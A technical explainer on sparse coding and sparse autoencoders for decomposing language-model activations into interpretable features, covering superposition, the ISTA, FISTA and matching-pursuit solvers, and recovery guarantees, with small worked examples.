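# Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders for extracting features from neural activations

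## Activations as sparse sums of feature directions

Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders are two methods for splitting the internal state of a neural network into parts that a person can interpret. Both assume that the long list of numbers a network computes at a given layer is approximately the sum of a few vectors from a much larger set, and that each vector in the set stands for one property of the input. Both methods must learn the set and find which of its vectors make up each state. Sparse coding finds them by solving a separate optimisation problem for each state, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a single trained function to predict them in one pass. Much of the recent work applies these methods to language models.

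### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them layer by layer. For each token, each layer computes an activation $x$, which is a vector of $M$ numbers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) studies a one-layer model in which $M$ is 512 and each number is the output of one neuron. The obvious way to interpret such a vector is to find out what makes each neuron fire, one neuron at a time.

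This mostly fails. One neuron in that model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues also cite a neuron in an older image classifier, Inception v1, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed one explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. They suppose that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. A space of $M$ dimensions has at most $M$ mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $M$. A network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons if their directions are allowed to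 overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference. When a later part of the network reads a feature by taking the dot product of $x$ with a fixed vector (a linear readout), the result also includes a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with that vector.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only one is active, the sign of $h$ identifies it. If both are active, they cancel and a decoder that uses the sign misses both, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Reserving the number for one feature and dropping the other gives an expected squared error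 of $p$. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p < 1/2$, and at $p = 0.05$ its error is a tenth as large.

A network can learn this tradeoff through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

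It is less settled how far this carries over to large networks, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem. If two features lie along two neuron axes and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are still orthogonal and nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$ if the neuron fires on one feature and $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ if it fires on two, so minimizing the loss favors a polysemantic neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity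 in a trained model comes from each possible cause. Superposition is a well-motivated working hypothesis, and methods that look for more features than dimensions rely on it.

### The model

In symbols, the hypothesis is

$$x \approx Da = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_N d_N .$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature direction, a unit vector in activation space. The dictionary $D$ is the matrix whose $N$ columns are these directions, with $N$ larger than $M$. The vector $a$ is the code of $x$. Its coefficients give the strength of each feature, and nearly all are zero. The features with nonzero coefficients form the support of the code. Its size is $K$, which much of the literature calls L0. In most work on neural networks the coefficients cannot be negative, since a feature such as French text is either absent or present to some degree. The approximation sign allows for the part of $x$ that the dictionary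 does not capture.

For scale, the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 directions for 512 neurons, and their largest has 131,072.

The equation gives every feature one direction and one number, at one layer, which excludes some things a network might do. Shi and colleagues point to evidence that some language models represent the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, which no single direction can describe. A dictionary fitted to such activations will still return a decomposition, but it will split the circle among several features.

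Even when the model is exactly right and somebody supplies $D$, the equation alone does not determine the code. It has $N$ unknowns and only $M$ equations. There must then be nonzero vectors $n$ with $Dn = 0$, and adding any multiple of such a vector to a code changes nothing:

$$D(a + tn) = Da + tDn = Da .$$

For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, there are at least 3,584 linearly independent coefficient vectors $n$ for which the weighted sum of the directions is zero. Adding any of these vectors to a code leaves the activation unchanged, so infinitely many codes fit the same activation, and they differ in which features are present.

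Sparsity can make the code for $x$ unique. Suppose two different codes, each with at most $K$ nonzero coefficients, gave the same $x$. Their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero coefficients, and $D$ would map it to zero. That can only happen if some set of at most $2K$ columns of $D$ is linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If no such set is dependent, at most one code with $K$ or fewer active features fits $x$ exactly.

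Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, gives a rough idea of how many dimensions this takes. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) states the condition as $M$ being at least of the order of $K \log(N/K)$. With 4,096 features, 20 of them active at once, this expression is about 106, well below 512, although the requirement also depends on a constant factor that the formula does not specify. The result also requires $D$ to approximately preserve the lengths of sparse vectors (the restricted isometry property). Random matrices of a suitable size have this property with high probability, but it has to be checked for the directions inside a trained network, and an analyst who does not know those directions cannot check it directly.

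Even when a sparse code is unique, it can be hard to find. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Solvers instead use greedy search or solve easier substitute problems.

### A dictionary of three directions

The smallest dictionary that shows all of this has $M = 2$ and $N = 3$. Take three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart,

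$$d_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),$$

with coefficients that are never negative. This toy dictionary is less artificial than it seems, since triangles are among the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in their trained networks.

The dot product of any two of these directions is $-1/2$, so every feature interferes with every other. For example, if $x = d_1 + d_2$, the dot product of $x$ with $d_1$ is $1/2$, although the coefficient of $d_1$ is 1.

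Adding the first two directions gives

$$d_1 + d_2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) = -d_3 ,$$

so the three directions sum to zero. It follows that adding the same amount $t$ to all three coefficients leaves the activation where it was:

$$(a_1 + t)\,d_1 + (a_2 + t)\,d_2 + (a_3 + t)\,d_3 = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 .$$

The activation $x = (1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ has the code $(1, 1, 0)$, but $(1.5, 1.5, 0.5)$ and $(3, 3, 2)$ produce the same point. Subtracting the smallest of the three coefficients from all of them gives the sparsest code, which has at least one zero. Each point of the plane has only one non-negative code that contains a zero. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and the sparsest code uses the two directions that border the wedge containing $x$.

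If negative coefficients were allowed, $(0, 0, -1)$ would also fit $x$. It has one active feature where $(1, 1, 0)$ has two, so a search for the sparsest code would return the wrong feature with the wrong sign. The general argument about $2K$ columns guarantees a unique code here only for $K = 1$, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so it does not cover $(1, 1, 0)$.

Sparsity is also an assumption about the data, and it can be wrong. If the network had activated the three features with strengths 3, 3 and 2, the sparsest code would still be $(1, 1, 0)$. If it had activated all three equally, $x$ would be zero, the same as when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues observe of this same arrangement that no decoder could tell those two cases apart.

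### Learning a dictionary and inferring a code

So far we have taken the dictionary $D$ as given, but for a real network it is unknown. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish two resulting problems. Dictionary learning is the search for $D$ from a large collection of activations. Sparse inference is the search for the code $a$ of one activation when $D$ is fixed. In practice, each problem depends on the other, because judging a candidate dictionary requires codes and computing codes requires a dictionary.

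In dictionary learning, accurate reconstruction does not show that the directions are right. Suppose that activations come from the toy dictionary, and that an analyst who does not know this proposes the four directions $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Every point in the plane is a non-negative sum of at most two of these directions, so the analyst's reconstruction error is zero, even though three of the four are wrong. The mistake shows up on inputs where $d_2$ or $d_3$ occurs alone, because the true dictionary needs one coefficient there and the analyst's needs two. If two features were active on every input, both dictionaries would use two coefficients almost everywhere, and the number of coefficients would no longer reveal the mistake. The evidence for a dictionary therefore comes from sparsity over many activations, and its strength depends on how varied the feature combinations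 in those activations are.

Sparse coding and SAEs learn dictionaries in similar ways. Both learn directions that allow a small reconstruction error with small or few coefficients, and O'Neill and colleagues write both training objectives in the same form. They differ mainly in sparse inference. Sparse coding runs a solver separately on each activation, while an SAE learns an encoder, usually one linear map, a bias and a simple thresholding function, and applies it to every activation. Statisticians call this amortised inference, since the computation goes into training the shared encoder once and each new input then needs very little.

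An SAE can therefore fail because its dictionary contains poor directions or because its encoder misjudges which good directions are active. The two failures look much the same to an analyst who examines only when a feature fires.

### History, and a confusion of names

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding in 1996 as an account of vision, before it was used on neural networks. They learned a dictionary from small patches of natural photographs, and its elements were short, oriented edges, similar to the patterns that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to.

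Later work applied the method to words. Language software had long represented each word by a fixed vector, and several groups found that these vectors split into sparse sums of meanings. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "apple", whose vector is a sum of 0.09 of a "dessert" direction, 0.11 of "organism", 0.16 of "fruit", 0.22 of "mobile&IT" and 0.42 of other things. Yun and colleagues then applied the method to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They learned one dictionary for all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer model, and used an iterative solver to find each activation's code, with non-negative coefficients.

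Researchers turned to autoencoders after *Toy Models of Superposition*. In 2022 Lee Sharkey and coworkers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, built artificial activations from known random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained a one-layer autoencoder on them with a penalty on its coefficients. The columns of its decoder came close to the true directions. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it quite possible that the autoencoder would reconstruct the activations well from the wrong features, as it did when the penalty was too weak. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and, separately, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published results on language models. The Anthropic group had first tried several classical dictionary-learning methods, but settled on an autoencoder because it scaled to billions of activations and because they worried that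 a stronger solver might find features that the network itself cannot access.

The term "sparse coding" has several meanings in this literature. In the strict sense, it is dictionary learning in which a solver finds the code of each activation by optimisation. In signal processing, it can also mean the inference step alone, with the dictionary held fixed. The Conjecture report uses the term for its autoencoder, because it counts autoencoders among many sparse-coding algorithms. Some 2023 posts that built on the report kept the label, so a bar marked "sparse coding" in their charts may represent a dictionary from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Whichever label a post uses, the method is an SAE if a trained encoder turns a new activation into a code in one pass.

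## Sparse coding: finding each code by optimisation

Sparse coding in the strict sense computes a fresh code for every activation, both while the dictionary is being learned and afterwards. Suppose for now that the dictionary $D$ is known. The most literal statement of sparse inference is

$$\min_a \|a\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x = Da,$$

where $\|a\|_0$ is the number of nonzero coefficients. Real activations contain parts that no dictionary captures, so a more practical version fixes the number of active features and minimises the error:

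$$\min_a \|x - Da\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|a\|_0 \le K .$$

Once the support is known, ordinary least squares gives the coefficients. The hard part is choosing the support. With 4,096 features and 20 of them active, there are about $7 \times 10^{53}$ possible supports. However, NP-hardness describes only the worst case, and the problem is easy for some dictionaries. For example, if the directions are orthogonal, the dot products of $x$ with them are the coefficients, and keeping the $K$ largest in magnitude solves the problem.

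### Replacing the count with a sum

The standard way around the search is to penalise the total size of the coefficients instead of their number:

$$\min_a \; F(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Da\|^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1 .$$

The L1 norm $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to accept to reduce that sum. Statisticians call this problem the lasso. It is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and simple descent methods can solve it.

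It is not obvious that penalising the sum should produce coefficients of exactly zero. The case of a single feature $d$ with a non-negative coefficient shows why it does. Write $v = d \cdot x$. Up to a constant, the objective is $\frac{1}{2}(v - a)^2 + \lambda a$, and its minimum is at

$$a = \max(0,\, v - \lambda).$$

If $v$ is below $\lambda$, the coefficient is exactly zero, because the slope of the L1 penalty is $\lambda$ for every positive coefficient, however small. A squared penalty $\lambda a^2$ would give $a = v/(1 + 2\lambda)$, which is never zero for positive $v$, because the slope of a squared penalty approaches zero as the coefficient does.

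The same formula reduces the coefficient of every surviving feature by $\lambda$, however strong the feature is. This bias, called shrinkage, comes from the substitution and would not occur if the penalty counted nonzero coefficients.

### ISTA

With many features there is no such simple formula, because overlapping directions make the best value of each coefficient depend on the others. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) instead solves a series of problems in which the coefficients are independent. Several groups derived it in different ways, including Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004) in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*. The derivation below follows *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009).

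Let $f(a) = \frac{1}{2}\|x - Da\|^2$ be the error term. Its gradient is $-D^\top(x - Da)$, and its curvature in any direction is at most $L$, the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. Around the current estimate $a^{(t)}$, the error therefore lies below a simple quadratic:

$$f(a) \le f(a^{(t)}) + \nabla f(a^{(t)}) \cdot (a - a^{(t)}) + \tfrac{L}{2}\|a - a^{(t)}\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side has no products of different coefficients. Adding the L1 penalty and minimising gives a separate one-feature problem for each coefficient, with the solution already found above. For non-negative codes, with step size $\eta = 1/L$, the update is

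$$a^{(t+1)} = \max\!\left(0,\; a^{(t)} + \eta D^\top (x - Da^{(t)}) - \eta\lambda \right),$$

taken coefficient by coefficient. The first part is a gradient step, which compares the residual $x - Da^{(t)}$ with every direction and raises the coefficients of those that match it. Subtracting $\eta\lambda$ and cutting off at zero is soft thresholding. If codes may be negative, soft thresholding moves each coefficient towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ and stops there. The objective never increases from one iteration to the next. (Beck and Teboulle leave out the factor $\frac{1}{2}$, so their $\lambda$ is twice the one here.)

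The three directions at 120 degrees from the previous section make a convenient test. Take $x = d_1 + d_2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. The largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$ is $3/2$, so the step size is $2/3$. Starting from zero, the residual is $x$ itself, and its dot products with the three directions are $0.5$, $0.5$ and $-1$. Multiplying by $2/3$ gives $0.333$, $0.333$ and $-0.667$, and subtracting $\eta\lambda = 0.033$ and cutting off at zero gives

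$$a^{(1)} = (0.3,\; 0.3,\; 0).$$

The third coefficient stays at zero from then on, because the residual always points away from $d_3$. The first two remain equal and follow the rule $a \leftarrow \frac{2}{3}a + 0.3$. Their values are 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.63, 0.72 and so on, converging to 0.9. The distance to 0.9 shrinks by a third at each iteration.

The support is right, but the coefficients are 0.9 where the true values are 1. More iterations would not help, since 0.9 is the exact minimiser. At any minimum, each active direction has a dot product of exactly $\lambda$ with the residual, and each inactive one has a dot product of at most $\lambda$, so the residual cannot be zero while any feature is active. A common remedy is to keep the support found by the L1 problem and refit the coefficients by least squares, which here gives 1 and 1. A smaller $\lambda$ also reduces the shrinkage, but it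 allows more nonzero coefficients that fit noise. In theory, $\lambda$ should be proportional to the noise level, but *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) notes that this level is usually unknown.

### FISTA and the locally competitive algorithm

ISTA can be slow. Beck and Teboulle prove that after $t$ iterations its objective exceeds the minimum by at most $L\|a^{(0)} - a^*\|^2/2t$, where $a^*$ is a minimiser, so halving this bound takes twice as many iterations. Their faster version, FISTA, applies the same update at a point slightly beyond the latest estimate, in the direction of the last move:

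$$y^{(t+1)} = a^{(t)} + \frac{\tau_t - 1}{\tau_{t+1}}\left(a^{(t)} - a^{(t-1)}\right), \qquad \tau_{t+1} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4\tau_t^2}}{2},$$

with $\tau_1 = 1$. The fraction starts at zero and approaches 1, so the method builds up momentum. The extra arithmetic is negligible, and the bound becomes $2L\|a^{(0)} - a^*\|^2/(t+1)^2$.

On the triangle, the first two coefficients are both 0.3, 0.5, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.88 over FISTA's first five iterations, compared with 0.3, 0.5, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.78 for ISTA. FISTA overshoots to 0.92 at the sixth iteration before it settles. The difference is much larger on hard problems. When Beck and Teboulle used both methods to sharpen a blurred photograph, FISTA had a lower objective after 100 iterations than ISTA had after 1,000. Both methods solve the same problem, so they converge to the same shrunken coefficients, but FISTA reaches them sooner.

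The locally competitive algorithm, which Christopher Rozell and colleagues proposed in 2008 as a model of how neurons might do sparse coding, turns the iteration into a continuous process. Each feature has an internal state $u_i$, and its coefficient is the thresholded state, $a_i = \max(0, u_i - \lambda)$. The states change according to

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = D^\top x - u - (D^\top D - I)\,a ,$$

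where $\tau$ is here a time constant. Each state moves towards the dot product of its direction with $x$, minus a contribution from every other active feature in proportion to their overlap. Features below the threshold have no effect on the others. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the same conditions as for a minimum of the L1 problem, so the process can settle only at a solution that ISTA could also reach. On the triangle the states settle at 0.95, 0.95 and $-0.1$, which gives the familiar coefficients 0.9, 0.9 and 0.

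### Explaining away

All three algorithms correct each feature's readout for the other active features. Written out for one feature, the dot product in the gradient step is

$$d_i \cdot (x - Da) = d_i \cdot x - \sum_j (d_i \cdot d_j)\, a_j .$$

When two directions have a positive overlap, a larger coefficient on one reduces the evidence for the other (an effect called explaining away), because both account for the same part of the activation.

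A second small dictionary shows it more clearly than the triangle, where all the overlaps are negative. Take

$$e_1 = (1, 0), \qquad e_2 = (0, 1), \qquad e_3 = (0.6, 0.8),$$

and let only the third feature be active, so that $x = e_3$. The dot products of $x$ with the three directions are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which makes all of them look present. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the minimiser of the L1 problem is $(0, 0, 0.95)$. Once $e_3$ has this coefficient, the residual has dot products of only 0.03 and 0.04 with $e_1$ and $e_2$, too little to justify any coefficient on them.

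ISTA converges slowly here. With step size $1/2$, the first iteration gives $(0.275, 0.375, 0.475)$, which already reconstructs $x$ fairly well but uses all three features. After that, the error hardly changes, and only the small penalty shifts weight from the first two features to the third. Both spurious coefficients reach zero only after more than 90 iterations, so stopping early would give a good reconstruction with the wrong support.

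If the support $S$ of the solution is known, the coefficients have an exact formula. Let $D_S$ contain only the active columns. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero on those columns gives

$$D_S^\top(D_S a_S - x) + \lambda \mathbf{1} = 0,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and therefore

$$a_S = (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}\left(D_S^\top x - \lambda \mathbf{1}\right).$$

For the triangle with $S = \{1, 2\}$,

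$$D_S^\top D_S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac43 & \tfrac23 \\ \tfrac23 & \tfrac43 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both entries of $D_S^\top x - \lambda\mathbf{1}$ are 0.45, so both coefficients are $\left(\frac43 + \frac23\right) \times 0.45 = 0.9$, as before. The shortfall of 0.1 is twice $\lambda = 0.05$ because the features overlap. By the same formula, shrinkage lowers each coefficient of two active features with overlap $\rho$ by $\lambda/(1 + \rho)$, which is $2\lambda$ when $\rho = -1/2$.

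Leaving the shrinkage term aside, the formula is a linear readout of $x$ for each active feature, with the rows of $(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}D_S^\top$ as the weight vectors. These vectors depend on $S$. In the triangle, the vector that reads the first feature is

- $(1, 0)$ if $d_1$ is the only active feature,
- $(1, 0.58)$ if $d_2$ is also active,
- $(1, -0.58)$ if $d_3$ is also active.

Each of these vectors has a dot product of 1 with $d_1$ and 0 with the other active direction, so it cancels the interference from that direction. For $x = d_1 + d_2$, the second vector gives the correct value of 1, while the first gives 0.5 and the third gives 0. In sparse coding, the vector used to read a feature therefore depends on which other features are active, and most of the solver's computation goes into determining which vectors to use.

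The correction also makes the readout more sensitive to noise. When two active directions have overlap $\rho$, the corrected vector has length $1/\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, and noise in $x$ grows by the same factor. This factor is 1.15 in the triangle but 3.2 at an overlap of 0.95, so two features with almost the same direction are hard to tell apart even when the support is known.

### Greedy pursuit

Another family of methods keeps the count of active features and builds the support one feature at a time. The simplest is matching pursuit. It starts with all coefficients at zero and the residual $r$ equal to $x$, and then repeats three steps:

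1. Compute the dot product of $r$ with every direction and select the direction $d_i$ with the largest one.
2. Add that dot product to $a_i$.
3. Subtract the same multiple of $d_i$ from $r$.

The algorithm stops after a set number of steps or when the residual is small enough. For non-negative codes, it also stops when no dot product is positive.

On the triangle with $x = d_1 + d_2$, the first two directions both have a dot product of 0.5 with $x$. Selecting $d_1$ gives it the coefficient 0.5 and leaves the residual $(0, 0.87)$. Now $d_2$ has the largest dot product, 0.75. Subtracting $0.75\,d_2$ leaves a residual that again has a positive dot product with $d_1$, so the method returns to $d_1$ and raises its coefficient to 0.875, then raises that of $d_2$ to 0.94. The coefficients keep approaching 1 without shrinkage but never reach it, because each correction to one coefficient changes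 the best value for the other.

Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this back-and-forth. It selects features in the same way, but after each selection it uses least squares to refit the coefficients of all the features selected so far, $a_S = (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}D_S^\top x$. The residual is then orthogonal to every selected direction, so the method never selects the same direction twice. On the triangle it selects $d_1$, then $d_2$, and the second refit gives the exact code $(1, 1, 0)$.

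The least-squares refit makes each step more expensive. Blumensath and Davies, in *In Greedy Pursuit of New Directions*, describe the tradeoff as one between the better performance of orthogonal matching pursuit and the more efficient implementations available for plain matching pursuit. Their compromise is to improve all the selected coefficients together by moving them in a well-chosen direction. Their *Gradient Pursuits* (2008) gives its name to the version that uses the gradient. After selecting a feature, gradient pursuit

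1. takes the dot products of the residual with the selected directions, $g = D_S^\top r$, which give the direction of steepest descent for the squared error,
2. computes how that direction would change the reconstruction, $c = D_S g$,
3. moves the coefficients by $\frac{r \cdot c}{c \cdot c}\, g$, the step that lowers the error most along this direction,
4. sets any negative coefficients to zero, if the code must be non-negative, and recomputes the residual.

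The first of these needs almost no extra work, because the selection step has already computed the dot products. The others need only matrix products, which suit graphics processors. Researchers have since used the method on dictionaries taken from trained SAEs. On the triangle, the method follows the same path as matching pursuit, because at each step the residual is orthogonal to one of the two selected directions, so only the other coefficient changes. With more features in the support, one step can adjust many coefficients at once.

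Greedy methods give direct control over $K$ and avoid shrinkage, but an early mistake can last. Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit have no step that removes a feature from the support once later selections make it unnecessary, whereas ISTA can lower any coefficient back to zero.

### Learning the dictionary, and the cost

When the dictionary is unknown, sparse coding minimises the same objective over both the codes and the dictionary, summed over many activations:

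$$\min_{D,\, a_1, \dots, a_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_i - Da_i\|^2 + \lambda\|a_i\|_1 \quad \text{with every column of } D \text{ of length at most } 1 .$$

The limit on the length of the dictionary vectors is necessary because doubling $D$ and halving every code would leave the reconstruction unchanged while halving the penalty. Mairal and colleagues explain that without this limit, the dictionary would grow indefinitely and the penalty would stop having any effect.

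The usual procedure alternates between two steps. With $D$ fixed, it runs a solver such as FISTA on each activation in a batch. With the codes fixed, it improves $D$, for example by the gradient step

$$D \leftarrow D + \eta \sum_i (x_i - Da_i)\, a_i^\top ,$$

and then rescales any column that has become too long. This update moves each direction towards the residuals of the activations in which its feature is active, weighted by the coefficient. If a direction points slightly the wrong way, those residuals tend to lean the same way, and the update corrects it.

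The problem is convex in the codes or the dictionary alone, but not in both together, so alternating between them can settle on a dictionary that is not the best one. Mairal and colleagues report a theorem by Rémi Gribonval and coworkers that the objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary and codes, with high probability, if the number of activations exceeds a constant times $MN^3$ and the dictionary and codes meet certain conditions. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, $MN^3$ is about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, far more than the billions of activations on which Bricken and colleagues trained. This condition is sufficient but may be much stricter than necessary. Even when it holds, it does not guarantee that a run from an arbitrary starting point will end near the true dictionary.

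Inference takes most of the computation. Comparing a residual with every direction takes $MN$ multiplications, about 2.1 million for this dictionary, and forming $Da$ takes up to $MN$ more. A one-pass encoder needs only $MN$ multiplications per activation, so 100 iterations of ISTA or FISTA take between 100 and 200 times as many, and 20 steps of matching pursuit take about 20 times as many. During training, the solver has to recompute codes as the dictionary changes, although starting from an activation's previous code can reduce the number of iterations.

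### When the solver finds the true code

A solver can reach the exact minimum of the L1 problem and still return the wrong features. Go back to the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that the network has activated the first two, each with strength 1. The activation is $x = (1, 1)$ and the true code is $(1, 1, 0)$, with an L1 norm of 2. But

$$0.25\,(1, 0) + 1.25\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1, 1),$$

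so the code $(0.25, 0, 1.25)$ fits equally well, with a norm of only 1.5. For small $\lambda$ the L1 problem returns this code, slightly shrunk. Orthogonal matching pursuit makes the same mistake, since the third direction has the largest dot product with $x$, 1.4 against 1 for each of the others.

Counting coefficients would not settle this case either, because both codes have two. In higher dimensions, the L1 norm can fail even when counting would succeed. In four dimensions, take $p_1 = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, $p_2 = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ and three further unit vectors $q_1, q_2, q_3$ whose first two entries are both 0.6 and whose last two entries form an equilateral triangle centred on zero. Any four of these five directions are linearly independent, so $p_1 + p_2$ is the only way to write $x = (1, 1, 0, 0)$ with two features. But $x$ also equals $(q_1 + q_2 + q_3)/1.8$, and the coefficients in this code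 have an L1 norm of 1.67, compared with 2 for the true code, so minimising the L1 norm selects three false features instead of the two true ones.

In both examples the false directions overlap strongly with the true ones, and the theory of recovery consists largely of ways to rule that out. The simplest measure is coherence, $\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$, the largest overlap between any two directions. In the absence of noise, a classical theorem guarantees that both L1 minimisation with exact reconstruction and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every code with

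$$K < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

active features. For the triangle, $\mu = 0.5$ and the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. ISTA still found $(1, 1, 0)$ there, because the theorem allows for codes of either sign and the requirement of non-negative coefficients ruled out the competing code $(0, 0, -1)$.

Coherence is easy to compute, but the guarantee is weak because it is based only on the worst pair of directions, as if every overlap could be that bad at once. No set of 4,096 unit vectors in 512 dimensions can have a coherence below about 0.041, so even for an ideal dictionary the theorem covers at most 12 active features.

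The restricted isometry property gives much better guarantees by considering groups of directions. A dictionary has this property at order $s$, with constant $\delta$, if

$$(1 - \delta)\|a\|^2 \le \|Da\|^2 \le (1 + \delta)\|a\|^2$$

for every code $a$ with at most $s$ nonzero coefficients. At order $2K$, any $\delta$ below 1 makes codes with $K$ active features unique, and if $\delta$ is small enough, L1 minimisation also finds them. For random dictionaries, the requirement is the one given earlier, that $M$ be at least of the order of $K\log(N/K)$. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows slightly less than in proportion to the number of active features, and only logarithmically with the size of the dictionary. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the example of a million features with 100 active at once, for which the expression is about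 920. Many language models have activations several times that size, although the unspecified constant factor could use up much of the margin.

Even for a known dictionary, checking the condition directly would mean examining every set of $2K$ columns. Mairal and colleagues note that no test that runs in a reasonable time gives guarantees with the same scaling. They also expect learned dictionaries to fail the condition, because these tend to contain strongly correlated directions. They advise caution in representing a signal by its code, since the code may not be unique.

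Without these conditions, only a weaker guarantee about reconstruction remains. Mairal and colleagues rank three goals from hardest to easiest: finding the right support, estimating the coefficients accurately, and recovering the signal $Da$ from noisy data. L1 methods provably make progress on recovering the signal even when the directions are strongly correlated, but interpreting a network depends on finding the right support. An analyst can try to make the codes more reliable by penalising overlap between directions during dictionary learning. This helps only if the network's own feature directions overlap little, because otherwise the penalty pushes the learned directions away from the true ones.

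## Sparse autoencoders: finding the code in one pass

A sparse autoencoder replaces the solver with one fixed function. In the design of Bricken and colleagues, which later work uses as its baseline, an encoder computes the code and a decoder turns it back into an activation:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Da + b_d .$$

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ acts on each entry separately. The encoder matrix $W$ has $N$ rows, one weight vector per feature, and the columns of the decoder matrix $D$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases by gradient descent to lower the average, over many activations, of

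$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1 .$$

The columns of $D$ still have length 1, for the same reason as in sparse coding. The objective is also the same up to constant factors, but the codes are no longer free variables. A sparse coding solver can improve one activation's code without affecting any other, but an autoencoder can improve it only by changing $W$ or a bias, which changes other codes too.

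The decoder bias $b_d$ is the point from which the feature directions start. Activations in a real network are not centred on zero, so without $b_d$ the dictionary would need some of its features to represent the offset that all activations share. Bricken and colleagues start $b_d$ at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Their autoencoders failed on toy problems until they applied this bias to both the input and the output. The encoder bias $b_e$ has one entry per feature. A negative entry sets a threshold that the readout must exceed before the feature counts as active, which screens out weak interference.

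If a feature's readout never exceeds its threshold, the ReLU passes no gradient back to its weights, and the feature can stay inactive permanently. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of features died this way without countermeasures. With two changes, they kept the share of dead features to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million features. They added a loss term that uses dead features to model the remaining reconstruction error, and they started training with $W = D^\top$, so that each feature's encoder row initially equalled its dictionary direction.

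### The encoder as one step of ISTA

With $W = D^\top$, no decoder bias and every entry of $b_e$ equal to $-\lambda$, the encoder is

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x - \lambda).$$

This is the first iteration of ISTA from a code of zeros, with step size 1. A smaller step size $\eta$ multiplies the whole code by $\eta$ and leaves the support unchanged. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) uses two ISTA steps as a block inside a language model and writes out both. Only the second step includes the correction for other active features, $-\eta D^\top D a^{(1)}$, because no feature is active before the first. An encoder of this form therefore detects features once, without correcting for other active features.

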